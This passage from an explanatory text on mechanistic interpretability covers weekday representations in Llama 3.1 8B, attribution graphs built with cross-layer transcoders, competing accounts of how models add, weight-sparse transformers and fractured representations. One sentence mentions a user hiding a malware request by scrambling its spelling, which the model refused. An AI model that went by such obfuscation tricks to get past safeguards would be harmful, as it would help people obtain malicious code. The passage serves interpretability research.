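The circle looks continuous, and the 2024 experiments suggested that points between two days might represent times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. Neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart on the circle. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. They then gave the model the beginning of a sentence about when a train leaves. Pushing the vector along the circle towards the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but pushing it in a direction off the circle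 changed the prediction by one or two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved a vector around the circle at constant speed in an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in the gaps between days. In ordinary text, the vectors clustered around the seven days, with few in the gaps. The output changed more smoothly when the researchers moved the vector the same way in a late layer, so this step-like response seems to develop as the network processes the vector.

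The model responds similarly to all activations near a given weekday, so each of the seven clusters is close to being a symbol. Unlike names, though, the clusters' positions are not arbitrary, because the model uses their order to calculate. The weekdays are discrete states in a numerical code, so describing them only as symbols or only as signals leaves out part of how they work.

### Tracing a single answer

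A list of features doesn't explain how a network gets from a question to an answer. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which diagram the steps a language model takes to produce one token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build them.

Besides attention heads, a language model's layers contain blocks of ordinary units, which process the information at each position in the text. The researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the blocks. It takes the input to a block and predicts the block's output using a few features from a large dictionary. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to the outputs of later blocks as well. To make a graph for a particular prompt, the researchers then do the following:

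1. Replace the units in the blocks with the transcoder's features.
2. Add back everything the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. The calculation now gives exactly the original output.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight between them.
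4. Remove the features and connections with little influence on the answer. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a dictionary of 30 million features to trace answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital city, and these combine with the Texas features to favour "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use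 a memorised shortcut alongside the reasoning.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features became weaker, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step, Texas, had therefore influenced the answer as expected from the graph.

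Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The figure is a subjective estimate about prompts they chose themselves, so it does not mean that they explained a quarter of the network.

Ameisen and colleagues made more formal measurements on a smaller, 18-layer model. Without error nodes or fixed attention, the version that uses the transcoder chose the same next token as the original model on 50 percent of test prompts. They had left out prompts that the original model got wrong, as well as the easiest ones, where it was at least 80 percent confident.

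They also calculated two scores for the graphs, both defined in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026). The completeness score, which was 0.80, is the average share of a node's input that comes from readable nodes rather than error nodes, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. The replacement score, which was 0.61, is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer through readable nodes only. It is lower because some influence can pass through error nodes at each step. If 80 percent of the influence at each step is readable, 64 percent remains after two steps and 41 percent after four. The newer transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* improved modestly on a comparable design, by 0.04 on the replacement score and 0.008 on the completeness score.

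Some graphs miss the most interesting step. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the attention heads attended to that word, because the method holds attention fixed. Anthropic has since extended the method to attention. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware by scrambling the spelling. The model refused, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

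The exact match in step 2 does not show that the graph has the right mechanism either, because the error nodes force the outputs to agree. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in both the graph's version of the model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are a good source of hypotheses about particular steps but a less reliable simulation of the whole model.

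### Two accounts of addition

Even when researchers can read the parts of a calculation, they may disagree about what the calculation is. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that the individual units that matter most when language models do arithmetic each follow a simple heuristic. A unit may respond when one of the numbers is in a certain range, or when the answer ends in a certain digit, and raise the scores of answers that fit. For 36 + 59, one unit might raise the scores of answers in the nineties and another might raise the scores of answers ending in 5, so 95 gets support from both even though neither unit calculates the sum.

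*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a much neater structure, in which a model represents each number with a helix described by nine quantities. One grows with the number, and the other eight are the sine and cosine of its position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The model combines the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum, much as the modular addition network combined angles, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer.

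Suppose each possible answer is scored by adding four cosines, one for each circle (2, 5, 10 and 100), so that the correct answer, 95, scores 4. The answer 94 scores only about 1.1, because a difference of one is a half turn on the circle for 2. But 85 scores about 3.8, because a difference of ten is a whole number of turns on the circles for 2, 5 and 10. These three circles fix the last digit, and the model needs the circle for 100 and the quantity for size to get the rest.

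Ameisen and colleagues found a similar division of labour when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computed the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, while others estimated the size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends as if the model had added 9 to 9.

They also explain why the model needs intermediate features that act like entries in a table. Before applying its threshold, a feature that reads both numbers directly computes a total of the form f(a) + g(b), plus a constant. Suppose this total is positive, making the feature active, for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two totals have the same sum as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because each pair of totals contains f(1), f(2), g(3), g(4) and the constant twice. At least one of the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must therefore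 be positive. The feature is then also active for a pair that adds up to 4 or 6, so no single feature of this type can be active for exactly the pairs that add up to 5.

The two accounts of addition conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that responds when the answer ends in 5 could be applying a threshold to the circle for 10, so Nikankin's heuristics may be the trigonometric method seen one unit at a time. Ameisen and colleagues think their features broadly fit both accounts, but the circles can't describe some important ones, such as those for sums that start with particular digits. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the calculation the helix covers, and whether a large collection of partial rules that usually gives the right answer should be called an algorithm.

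If the helix accounts for nearly everything, a page of mathematics can describe how the model adds. If the heuristics are the better account, the description is a long list of rules, each easy to read, rather like R1's. Neither account matches the method children learn, adding in columns and carrying digits. The shortest symbolic description, a + b, predicts the model's correct answers but not that suppressing the 6 would produce 98.

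### Networks trained to have few connections

The number of connections can make a network hard to describe even when its features are readable. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer model of 2.9 million parameters as direct connections between readable units, such as tokens and features, and gets about 331 million weights. Many of these seem to be accidents of packing so many connections into so few parameters. One of the largest, for example, made "utions" more likely after "IN", although the two never occurred together in the training data.

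Deleting the 70 percent of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85 percent raised it by 0.1. But the remaining 15 percent is about 50 million weights, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. A better set of features might reduce that number, but with this one, the readable description is much larger than the network.

Engineers can instead train a network to have few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights had to be zero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of several simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar loss. Deleting only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task, so the model depended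 on that circuit.

One task was to close a quoted string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. These steps read almost like a program, although the network computes them by multiplying and adding, as a dense network does.

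For a model of a given size, forcing more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by current standards. They have also trained sparse models together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between a sparse model's activations and those of an existing dense model. If bridges work well at scale, people could learn about a capable model by studying a readable one.

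*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense model Pythia 70M. Both kinds of model are equally numerical, so the difference in readability must come from how training organised them.

### The same picture from two networks

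In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compare networks that produce the same output but differ internally. Each network draws a picture by calculating the colour of each point from its coordinates. One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose which images to develop further. The researchers trained another network of the same design, in the usual way, to draw the same skull.

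The pictures look almost identical. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the other network tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a face. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's representation fractured, because it splits up information that belongs together, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce such representations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two such networks can be equivalent when we only observe them but differ when we intervene.

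The comparison involves small networks that each draw one picture, so it is weak evidence about language models. The experiments on Claude's J-space give mixed evidence. A single edit changed the answers to all the questions about France, whereas a model with a fractured representation of the country would need a separate edit for each question. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, the edit changed which language Claude named but not which language it wrote in, which looks more like fracture.
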